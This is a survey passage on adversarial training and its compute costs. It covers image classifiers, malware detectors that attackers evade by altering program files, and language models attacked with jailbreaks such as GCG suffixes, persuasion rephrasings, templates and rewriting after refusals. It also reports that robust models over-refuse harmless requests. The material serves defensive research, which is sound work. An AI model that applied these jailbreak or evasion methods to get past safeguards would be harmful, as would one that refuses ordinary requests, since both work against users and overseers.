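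Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, found a similar trade-off for random rotations of up to 180° either way, which are closer to what a camera might produce than worst-case rotations are. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack is PGD with $\varepsilon = 8$.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
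|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks only | 80.08 | 44.88 | 33.07 |
| Pixel attacks on rotated pictures | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |
| Pixel attacks, then rotations | 85.46 | 0.00 | 83.99 |
| Rotations, then pixel attacks | 81.03 | 45.80 | 33.19 |
| Both, with gradually increasing difficulty | 64.96 | 36.01 | 61.41 |

Training on one family after the other doesn't work, because the model loses the robustness it learned first. The method in the last row widens the rotations from 120° to 150° and then 180°, and raises $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 4 and then 8, each time the learning rate drops. This beats training at full difficulty from the start on all three measures without adding any attack steps. Raising only $\varepsilon$ gives nearly the same accuracy on rotated pictures, 61.07%, but just 33.63% under the pixel attack. Much of the benefit may come from easier early training, since accuracy on unaltered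 pictures also rises by ten points.

The trade-off is milder when the families overlap. When Zhang and Wang trained with several steps on both pixel perturbations and small pixel movements, accuracy under the pixel attack was 50.4%, compared with 44.9% for a model trained on pixel perturbations alone. Moving a pixel by 0.3 pixels changes its value only slightly in most parts of a picture, so the two attacks often have similar effects. However, the joint model trained for three times as many passes through the data. Its accuracy under the movement attack was also lower, at 60.2%, compared with 70.8% for a model trained only on movements.

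Their single-step results look even better, at 64.0% under a 20-step pixel attack, but fall to 52.7% under a 100-step attack. One variant of their method scores higher under FGSM than on unaltered images, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

Training on one family can also make gradient attacks from another family useless. Tramèr and Boneh found this on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Models trained on the usual pixel perturbations learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. An attacker who may change a few pixels by a large amount can push them over the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD doesn't find these changes. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on gradient attacks from three such families at once, gradient attacks from two of them again failed to find the model's errors. Its accuracy was only 52% when the evaluation included attacks that don't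 use gradients.

A model that resists each family separately may not resist a mixture. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine the two in one image, using a share $\beta$ of the full rotation and shift range and $1-\beta$ of the pixel budget. This lowered the accuracy of the model trained on the higher-loss attack from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. That model had trained on both families, but never on both in the same image. Another likely reason is that a small rotation can do nearly as much harm as a large one, so the attacker loses little by giving up part of the rotation range and can change pixels as well.

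## When the cheap attack is of a different kind from the real one

Many malware detectors first convert a program file into a list of numbers called features, such as the file's size or whether it uses a certain system function, and a model then classifies the list. During training, the defender can attack the model by changing these numbers, which takes a fraction of a second. A real attacker has to change the file itself, and the file must still run and do the same thing.

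### Changing the numbers and changing the object

Let $z$ be an object, such as a program, a sentence or a record of network traffic, and let $x = \phi(z)$ be its features. A feature-space attack changes $x$ directly. A problem-space attack changes $z$ and recomputes the features from it. The two differ because many values of $x$ don't correspond to any object.

Suppose a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) uses the total bytes sent, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. Ten connections of 1,200 bytes give the features 12,000, 10 and 1,200. PGD might raise the total to 12,500 and lower the bytes per connection to 1,150, but ten connections of 1,150 bytes add up to only 11,500. No traffic can have this combination of features, so learning to classify it correctly may not help against a real attack. Pixel perturbations don't have this problem because almost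 any set of pixel values is a picture.

Attackers who modify Android malware face a similar restriction. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *REPLICANT* that most features used in Android malware detection record whether an app contains a particular item. An attacker can turn a feature on by adding code, but turning one off may mean removing code that the malware needs.

A constrained feature-space attack is a compromise that changes the numbers but follows known rules, such as the multiplication above. Someone has to write those rules, and a list of numbers can satisfy all of them without describing a real object. Problem-space attacks take even more work to develop, and according to *CaFA* (2025), there is no known general technique for producing them across domains.

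### The same number of cheap and realistic examples

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a defender can train on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, and still resist realistic ones. It compares the two kinds on three tasks with seven datasets, using the same number of examples from each attack.

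| Task | Cheap attack | Seconds per example | Realistic attack | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | TextFooler | 0.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 | FENCE | 0.95 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 | AIMED | 45.3 |

The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news items. The DeepWordBug attack substitutes letters and leaves obvious misspellings, while TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's. Each model trained for one pass on unaltered text and four on attacked text. The tests also included PWWS, another synonym attack, which none of the models had trained on.

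FENCE, the realistic botnet attack, is a constrained feature-space attack that follows gradients, as PGD does, but adjusts related features together so that the result still describes possible traffic. AIMED changes Windows program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The malware detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradients for PGD to follow. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ran PGD on a separate neural network and retrained the forest on the results.

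The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Tested with | Standard training | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
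| Botnet, Neris | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

On text, training on the low-compute examples gave 12% to 31% of the improvement against TextFooler that training on TextFooler examples gave, and 36% to 56% of the improvement against PWWS. The PWWS comparison is fairer because neither model had trained on PWWS. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the largest gap between the two kinds of training is 16.94 points, for tweets under PWWS, but the gap for tweets under TextFooler is 24 points.

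For botnet detection, training on PGD examples worked as well as training on FENCE examples and did less harm to ordinary performance. On Virut, training on FENCE lowered the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the detector separates botnet traffic from normal traffic, from 79.96 to 71.91, while training on PGD lowered it only to 78.75. The robustness result depends on a single gradient-based test. PGD training might have masked the gradients, causing FENCE to miss remaining errors, and Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report a gradient-free test that could rule this out. Both kinds of training also got perfect scores, so the test can't show which is better.

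For malware, retraining on AIMED examples removed about 80% of the errors. Retraining on PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 0.58 points, or about six of the 1,069 files tested. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a constrained feature-space attack that took 36 seconds per example. Retraining on its examples lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.75%, even though they all obeyed the known rules for program files.

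### More of the cheap examples

The defender could use the faster attacks to make more examples in the same time. On text, Dyrmishi and colleagues extended DeepWordBug training from five passes to twenty, but the model never became as robust as one trained for five passes with TextFooler. This comes close to a comparison at equal compute. If the first pass still used unaltered text, nineteen attacked passes with DeepWordBug at 0.15 seconds each take 2.85 seconds per sentence, and four with TextFooler at 0.7 seconds each take 2.8.

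For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and robust accuracy stayed flat. They conclude that unrealistic examples that don't help on a small scale never will, whatever the budget, but a fourfold increase can't establish that. Making 6,000 PGD examples takes only 12 seconds, while the 1,500 AIMED examples took almost 19 hours, long enough for PGD to make about 34 million. The MoEvA2 result is stronger evidence, since making 6,000 of its examples takes about 60 hours, three times as long as the AIMED set, and they didn't help either.

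### Direction and distance

To explain why the tasks differ, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how each attack moves an input. Let $x_c$ and $x_r$ be the cheap and realistic versions of the same original $x$. The cosine similarity compares the directions of the two changes:

$$\cos = \frac{(x_c-x)\cdot(x_r-x)}{\|x_c-x\|\,\|x_r-x\|}.$$

It is 1 when the attacks move the input in the same direction and 0 when the directions are at right angles. (These are changes to the input, whereas the angles März measured were between gradients for the weights.)

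The second measure, "aggressiveness", describes how far an attack moves the input:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|}{\|x^{nn}-x\|}.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. Suppose a malicious file has two features, both zero, and the nearest harmless file is 5 units away. A realistic attack that moves the malicious file to $(3,4)$ has an aggressiveness of 1. A low-compute attack that moves it to $(0.5,0)$ has an aggressiveness of 0.1. The cosine similarity between the two changes is 0.6.

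The table gives the averages and the share of the realistic examples' improvement that the cheap examples achieved. For text, the share is based on the TextFooler test. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out the news dataset because it has more than two classes.

| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
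| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples are useful only if they move in the same direction as realistic ones, move about as far and change the same features. The malware result fits this, because PGD barely moved the files and the cosine of 0.39 corresponds to an angle of about 67° between the two directions.

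But the two measures, direction and distance, don't explain why low-compute examples worked so much better for botnets than for text. The directions are about equally similar in both tasks, and the distances match better for text. On Neris and Virut, FENCE moved the traffic about four times as far as PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the distances similar because the differences, 0.37 and 0.41, are small in absolute terms.

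To explain the text result, they add that TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's. For botnets, they point out that both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Both explanations are plausible, but each came after the results and applies to a different task.

The numbers are also hard to compare between tasks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured changes to the features for botnets and malware, but changes in the model's last hidden layer for text. Any attack that succeeds against a two-class model has to move the input towards the other class in that layer, so some of the similarity between the text attacks probably comes from measuring them there.

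The malware distances appear to contain an error. The reported standard deviation is 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02. Distances can't be negative, so a mean that small with a standard deviation that large would require hundreds of millions of examples. The two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's mean of 42.26, and the typical file's distance is much smaller.

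Three tasks are enough to refute a general rule. Training on impossible examples protected the botnet detector against the realistic attack it was tested on, but didn't protect the malware detector. However, the tasks also differ in their models, attacks and training methods. The botnet detector trained on fresh examples throughout, while the malware detector was retrained once on a fixed set. In the malware task, PGD's changes differ greatly from AIMED's in both direction and length, so the study can't separate the effects of the two differences. One way to separate them would be to lengthen PGD's changes to match AIMED's, without altering their direction, and retrain on the result.

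A defender could still use the two measures as a warning. Both require some realistic examples, but AIMED could generate a hundred in about 75 minutes. A low cosine similarity would be a reason to doubt the cheap attack before using compute to train with it.

### Shortening the realistic attack

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, kept the training attack realistic and reduced the compute it needed. They defended MalConv, a detector that reads the bytes of a program file directly. Changing a byte carelessly can break a program, but the three attacks they defended against preserve what the program does. IPR replaces instructions with equivalent ones, Disp moves blocks of code, and Kreuk adds bytes that never run.

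In earlier work, IPR took 4,424 seconds per file. One pass through the training data needs 55,000 batches with four attacked files each, which would take about 31 years at that speed. Lucas and colleagues limited the training attacks to between one and ten iterations, or sweeps through the program, although the evaluation attacks could use 200. They also fixed slow code, which cut a five-iteration IPR attack from 2,116 seconds to 132, and ran the work on more than 140 parallel processes. A full pass through the data then took between one and ten days.

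The table shows how often a Disp attack of up to 200 iterations got a malicious file past the detector.

| Disp iterations in training | Seconds per training example | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% |
| 10 | 101 | 9% |

With pixel perturbations, the first attack iteration gives most of the benefit of training, and later ones add less and less. Extra iterations matter more for IPR. Training with one iteration cut attack success from 26% to 18%, and training with ten cut it to 7%, probably because repeated sweeps combine several kinds of edit. Nobody has trained on the full 200 iterations, so it is unknown how much more protection they would give.

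Random edits of the same kind helped much less. Training on random Disp edits lowered attack success only from 90% to 78%, while training on Disp edits chosen with the gradient lowered it to 13%. The gradient-guided attacks took at most 20% longer than the random edits for Disp and Kreuk, and were faster for IPR.

Training on one attack sometimes protected against another. Ten-iteration Disp training lowered IPR's success rate from 26% to 13% and Kreuk's from 84% to 55%. IPR training did little against the other two. A model trained on all three attacks let through 14% of Disp attacks, 13% of IPR attacks and 21% of Kreuk attacks. But when set to flag one harmless file in a thousand, it caught 91% of unaltered malware, down from 96% before adversarial training.

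### Files that don't run

Lucas and colleagues also tried Greedy, a low-compute perturbation that overwrites the most influential bytes without checking whether the program still runs. Training on it lowered attack success from 90% to 67% for Disp, from 26% to 22% for IPR and from 84% to 54% for Kreuk. It also reduced the share of unaltered malware caught from 96% to 86%. At that point, training on realistic examples seemed clearly better.

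*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from much the same group, reversed that ranking. It introduced GreedyBlock, which groups the changed bytes into one to five continuous blocks, similar to the pattern that Disp and Kreuk leave in a file. The altered files still don't run. GreedyBlock also changes the training, using one altered file per batch instead of four, up to three passes through the data, and dropout, which randomly ignores part of the input or network so that the model can't rely on a few bytes.

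The best GreedyBlock model let through at most 17% of files under any of the tested attacks, compared with 33% for the model trained on all three realistic attacks. The GreedyBlock model also caught 96% of unaltered malware, the same share as the original detector. Training it took about 11 days of processor time, while training on the realistic attacks took about 173 days.

This is strong evidence that a training example doesn't have to be a working program, but the comparison favours GreedyBlock. The winning model was the best of 375, chosen using the same 100 malicious files and attacks that produced the reported score. The 11 days cover only the winning run, and attacking all the models to find it took several months. The realistically trained model came from the earlier study and was trained without dropout or the extra passes, so those changes may explain some of the improvement. A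 direct test would train one model on realistic examples and another on block-shaped ones, with every other setting the same.

The months of testing also show that strong attacks can be too slow for routine evaluation. An IPR attack with up to 200 iterations took an average of 908 seconds per file. Lucas and colleagues therefore trained a predictor of robustness that uses quick measurements, such as the success of the fast Kreuk attack and the size of the model's gradients. Its predictions correlated with measured robustness at 0.90 or higher, which is good enough to choose which models to test fully.

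### Realistic attacks also differ

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, argue that malware defenders should train on the full range of changes an attacker can make, and possibly only on those. They worry that training on impossible changes can weaken a model against possible ones. GreedyBlock is a counterexample to training only on possible changes, but their results show that realistic training can work very well. They tested a model from a commercial antivirus product that classifies programs using reports of what each program did when it ran. Their training attack learns by trial and error which feasible changes to make. After several rounds of attack and retraining, its success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

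That result applies to a fixed list of changes. McFadden and colleagues found that robustness declines when the attacker gains changes that the defender didn't use in training. They also compared training an Android malware detector against two attacks that used the same realistic changes and differed only in how they chose among them. Training on REPLICANT, which learns a general strategy from many files, kept both attacks' success rates below 17%. Training on the older attack, APG, left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Realistic examples are therefore not enough if the training attack chooses poorly among the available changes.

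Malware also changes over time, so defenders have to keep updating their detectors. McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary updates restored accuracy on new malware but eroded the robustness gained from adversarial training. An update method designed to preserve robustness maintained both.

Some evaluations now test the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with one track for attacks that change the features and another for attacks that change the apps themselves. A detector qualifies only if it flags at most 1% of harmless apps, which prevents it from scoring well by flagging every app.

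A defender can also choose features that an attacker can't exploit, instead of training against attacks. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that an attacker can alter almost any feature of a program file by adding useless material to it. It connects robustness to monotonic detectors, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases. If the attacker's changes can only increase the features, they can't lower the score, so the defender doesn't need to train against them.

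## Limited attacks in the training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are wordings of a request that get a harmful answer anyway. A jailbreak has to be text, which a language model reads as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed list). PGD can't search over text directly because it changes its input in small steps, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens.

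The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a short string of tokens to the request. At each step it uses a gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on a sample of them to see which works best. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts 128 trial replacements and one gradient calculation per step, which together take about as much compute as 131 forward passes. At 131 passes per step, the 500 steps of GCG used in the *MixAT* (2025) tests take about 65,500 forward passes per request, while ten steps of PGD on a picture take about 30.

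The objective also changes, because a chat model has no single correct label. *MixAT* describes the loss that most of this work uses. Let $\hat x$ be the attacked version of a harmful request, $\hat y$ a harmful answer to it and $y_s$ a safe one, and let $u$ and $v$ be an ordinary prompt and its answer. The defender minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(v \mid u)\big].$$

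The training objective makes the harmful answer less likely and the safe one more likely, while its last term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The training attack looks for the prompt $\hat x$ that makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely, so even a perfect search could miss a prompt that leads to a different harmful answer.

### The substitutes of 2024

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model on a pool of GCG strings. At each training step it improves some of the strings a little instead of starting a new search, so the search continues as the model changes. Training a model with 7 billion parameters this way still took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards.

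Two other methods from that year avoid the search over text. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) runs PGD on the embeddings of a harmful request, keeping the total change $\delta$ within $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Usually no text produces the altered embeddings, so these attacks resemble the impossible feature lists in malware training.

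### Continuous changes around rephrased requests

The MixAT method combines the two approaches. It first rephrases the harmful request, using a stock of persuasion strategies that takes little compute to apply, and then runs the continuous attack on the embeddings of the rephrased version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of $x$, the attack searches

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

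A rephrased request can lie far from the original in embedding space, outside the region that CAT covers. By default, MixAT starts from a rephrasing in half of the batches and from the original request in the rest.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that answers most harmful requests before this training. The three middle columns give attack success, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. "Any attack" counts a request as a success if the plain wording or any of six attacks works. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers.

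| Training attack | Estimated cost | Rephrasing | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | $192 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Continuous (CAT) | $20 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Latent (LAT), more robust variant | $8 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| Rephrasings only | $9 | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | $11 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
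| MixAT with some GCG strings | $80 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

R2D2 stops GCG completely but does little against rephrasing, and training on rephrasings alone has the opposite weakness. Continuous training uses embeddings that nobody could type instead of text attacks. It lowers GCG's success from 85% to 12.5%, so such embeddings can be useful training examples, but 67.5% of the requests still get through when the attacker may try every attack. The gap is wider on Llama3-8B, where continuous training reduces success to zero for plain requests but only from 90% to 82.5% for any attack.

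These percentages come from 40 requests, so MixAT's 15% is six requests, and with sampling error the true rate could be from about 7% to 29%. (The text of *MixAT* gives 12.5%, a difference of one request.) Even 29% is well below 67.5%. MixAT's advantage over a simpler variant, which trains on rephrasings and continuous changes separately, is only three requests on this model and five on Llama3-8B.

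*MixAT* claims an attack success rate below 20%, against more than 50% for earlier defences. Its own results on Llama3-8B contradict both figures, with 25% for MixAT and 40% for a LAT model released by other researchers. When the MixAT team retrained LAT with the public code, attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time, so LAT may do better when trained by people with more experience of it. The LAT variant in the table also badly damaged the model, reducing its accuracy on an easy science test from 81.0% to 31.7%. Another variant answered 93.2% of the harmless requests but let through 97.5% of the harmful ones.

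A model can look robust partly because it refuses too much. MixAT models based on Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke mistaken refusals, compared with at least 98% before training. Ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals than this test produces. The defender can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness afterwards without more training. MixAT trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, and multiplying these weights by a number between 0.5 and 1 kept much of the robustness with little loss of ability.

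MixAT finishes training sooner than CAT because it runs for 300 steps instead of 760, but each step takes about 48 seconds, compared with 32 for CAT on the same two graphics cards. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training examples, with only 100 search steps each, made training nearly eight times as long.

As with rotations, training works better when the defender generates new attacks against the current model as it trains. When the defender generated all the attacks against the original model before training, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded roughly doubled, to 25% on Zephyr-7B and 52.5% on Llama3-8B.

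### Short strings against longer ones

A defender who does train on searched strings can save compute by keeping them short. Shorter strings have fewer positions to search and need less memory. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) derives that training on strings with a length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to resist added strings with a length proportional to $M$. If attackers make their strings four times as long, the defender's strings only have to double in length.

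The proof uses a simplified attack in place of a real jailbreak and gives a growth rate without the constants, so a defender can't use it to choose between training on ten tokens and twenty. The same work also reports training five widely used language models on GCG strings of various lengths and testing them on strings of other lengths. The result resembles the one for programs, where training on one edit helped against five. But it covers only larger changes of the same kind, and the R2D2 results show that training on added strings may do little against a rephrased request.

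### When both sides double their compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly robustness grows with the compute that the attacker and the defender each use. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers, which decide, for example, whether an email is spam. This let them count errors without judging whether an answer is harmful.

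Their training method resembles R2D2. In each round they attack 200 examples with GCG, add the results to a pool, and train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. When sampling from the pool, they favour recent attacks and those with a high loss. They increase the number of search steps from 8 to 64 during training, because attacks with a fixed number of steps soon stop finding errors. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The models also withstood attacks with 128 search steps, twice the maximum used in training.

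To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute $A$ needed for a 2% success rate against the compute $D$ used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the trend is roughly a straight line, so

$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 at every model size on the spam task, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much.

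This compares growth rates, not how much compute each side uses today. The defender uses $D$ once, but the attacker uses $A$ for every input. In one experiment on the spam task, adversarial training used 0.001% of the compute used to pretrain the model. An attack on a single email with a tenth of that compute then succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% before. The whole line is higher for larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though they are extrapolating from models that were already small at the time of the tests.

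At least on these tasks, a larger model isn't the better choice for a defender with a fixed compute budget. Large models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on one with 12 billion parameters, but on the spam task some larger models were easier to attack than smaller ones.

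Random search, which trained models well against rotations, was a poor training attack here. Howe and colleagues also trained on strings of ten random tokens, with 1,024 tries per example at first and 2,048 at the end. GCG success against the smallest models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. Compute explains part of the difference between random and GCG training. At 131 passes per step, the GCG training attack started with about the same budget as the random one and ended with four times as much. The number of possible strings must also matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten, so a few thousand draws have almost no chance of coming near the worst one.

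Robustness also depended on where the attacker put the string. During training, the string always came at the end of the text. Large models kept most of their robustness when the attacker put it 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Moving the string reduced robustness far more than doubling the search steps did.

### Robustness as a function of attacker compute

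A success rate after ten attempts doesn't account for the compute each attempt takes, although one GCG step can take many times as much as trying a ready-made template. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore propose plotting attack success against the attacker's average compute per request. For each limit on the number of attempts, they measure the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded and the compute it has used so far. They then use the curve to find the compute at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

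The table gives this figure for some of their models, in trillions of arithmetic operations. "Rewriting" uses a second language model to improve the request after each refusal, and "templates" inserts the request into one of eight fixed prompts that disguise it. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training.

| Model | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
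| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Templates take the least compute against every model. A defender who increases the compute GCG needs may gain little, because a sensible attacker would use templates instead. The last two rows show the effect of reinforcement learning on adversarial requests in natural language. It increased the compute needed for rewriting by 43% and for templates by 16%, but it made GCG more effective. After ten steps, GCG succeeded on 67% of requests instead of 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the natural language used in training and the odd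 strings that GCG finds.

"Not reached" is a weaker result than it sounds, since no attack had more than ten attempts, and GCG often needs hundreds. The effect of model size also depends on how compute is counted. GCG uses 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, but the model is about 15 times larger, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model. For templates, compute rises by a factor of only 2.8. This figure includes a separate judge model that checks each answer, and on the smallest model the judge accounts for most of the compute. Attackers who can read the answers themselves don't need the judge, and without it their compute would rise much more steeply with model size. The success rate of templates after ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%, which is better evidence that size gives little protection against them.

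The absolute figures also need checking. A judge with 8 billion parameters reading the stated average of about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens would use at least 29 trillion operations per answer. That is more than several of the totals in the table, which would be consistent with a judge that read about 500 tokens.

None of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence, and published defences that did well against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. A risk curve depends on the attack that produced it, so it gives only an upper bound on the compute an attacker would need.

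### An attacker that learns during training

Another way to keep the training attack up to date is to train a second language model to write the attacks. The attacker gets a reward when it succeeds, and the defender learns from the successful attacks. The attacker may keep repeating one trick, which gives the defender less to learn from.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much less varied an attacker's attacks became over 24 rounds of training. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and the defender updated after every second round. Tava used a separate model to convert the attacks into embeddings, then divided the average distance between attacks for the same request by the average before training. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start.

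| Training | Variety after 12 rounds | Variety after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Attacker only | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Attacker and defender, slower attacker learning | 0.995 | 0.705 |

A changing defender delayed the loss of variety in the attacks but didn't prevent it. By the last few rounds of joint training, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Slower learning preserved more variety, but the attacker succeeded less often. When Tava compared points in training with similar success rates, the slower attacker's attacks were less varied than those of the attacker trained at full speed with a defender.

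Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to the reward, which counted only success. From the start, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. Rewarding only success could therefore push the attacker towards the kinds of attack that already work. This explanation is plausible, but Tava didn't test it by changing the reward. The obvious experiment would be to reward variety.

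Each setting had only one run. Joint training and attacker-only training were identical until the first defender update, yet their variety scores already differed by 0.16 after two rounds. The gap at round 12 is larger, but chance could account for part of it.

The defender in this experiment was also weak. Each update used at most 64 attack examples, so over the whole run the defender trained on no more than 768 of the 36,864 attacks the attacker wrote. In the last rounds of joint training, 57% to 65% of the attacks still succeeded. Almost all the compute went into improving the attacker. The results don't show how much robustness a defender loses when the attacks become more similar.

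### Extra compute at answer time

A defender can also use compute when the model answers instead of during training, as with voting on rotated pictures. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that letting a model reason for longer made it more resistant to many text jailbreaks. The benefit was much smaller for altered pictures. The most reasoning they tried lowered the attack success rate on one OpenAI model from 46% to 39%.

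McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, argue that extra compute helps only if training has prepared the model for inputs similar to the attacked one. They compared three related models that answer questions about pictures: one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with extensive training. Each picture contained a written insult, and a PGD attack altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. In half the tests, the prompt also told the model to ignore any text in the picture.

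This instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 attack steps from 12.4 to 21.1 on the model with extensive adversarial training, so the attack was much harder. On the model with moderate adversarial training, the loss went from 7.0 to 7.2, which is within the variation between runs. On the model without adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction.

This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because it has only two runs per setting and the three models differ in more than the amount of adversarial training. A cleaner test uses one reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 with 20 billion parameters, before and after adversarial fine-tuning of the part that processes images. Longer reasoning added little robustness before the fine-tuning but a significant amount afterwards. A defender whose model has had no adversarial training should therefore probably put compute into that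 before longer reasoning. However, this evidence comes from attacks on images, and Zaremba's text results suggest that reasoning can help against weaker attacks even without adversarial training.

### Attackers who retrain the model

When a developer releases a model's weights, the attacker no longer has to find a clever prompt. Fine-tuning the model on harmful questions and answers can remove its refusals. Some defences try to prevent this by simulating the attack during training. If $\theta'$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack on $\theta$, the defender minimises

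$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'),$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, and $R$ penalises an attacked model that has become harmful. Some defences instead choose $R$ so that the attacked model stops working altogether.

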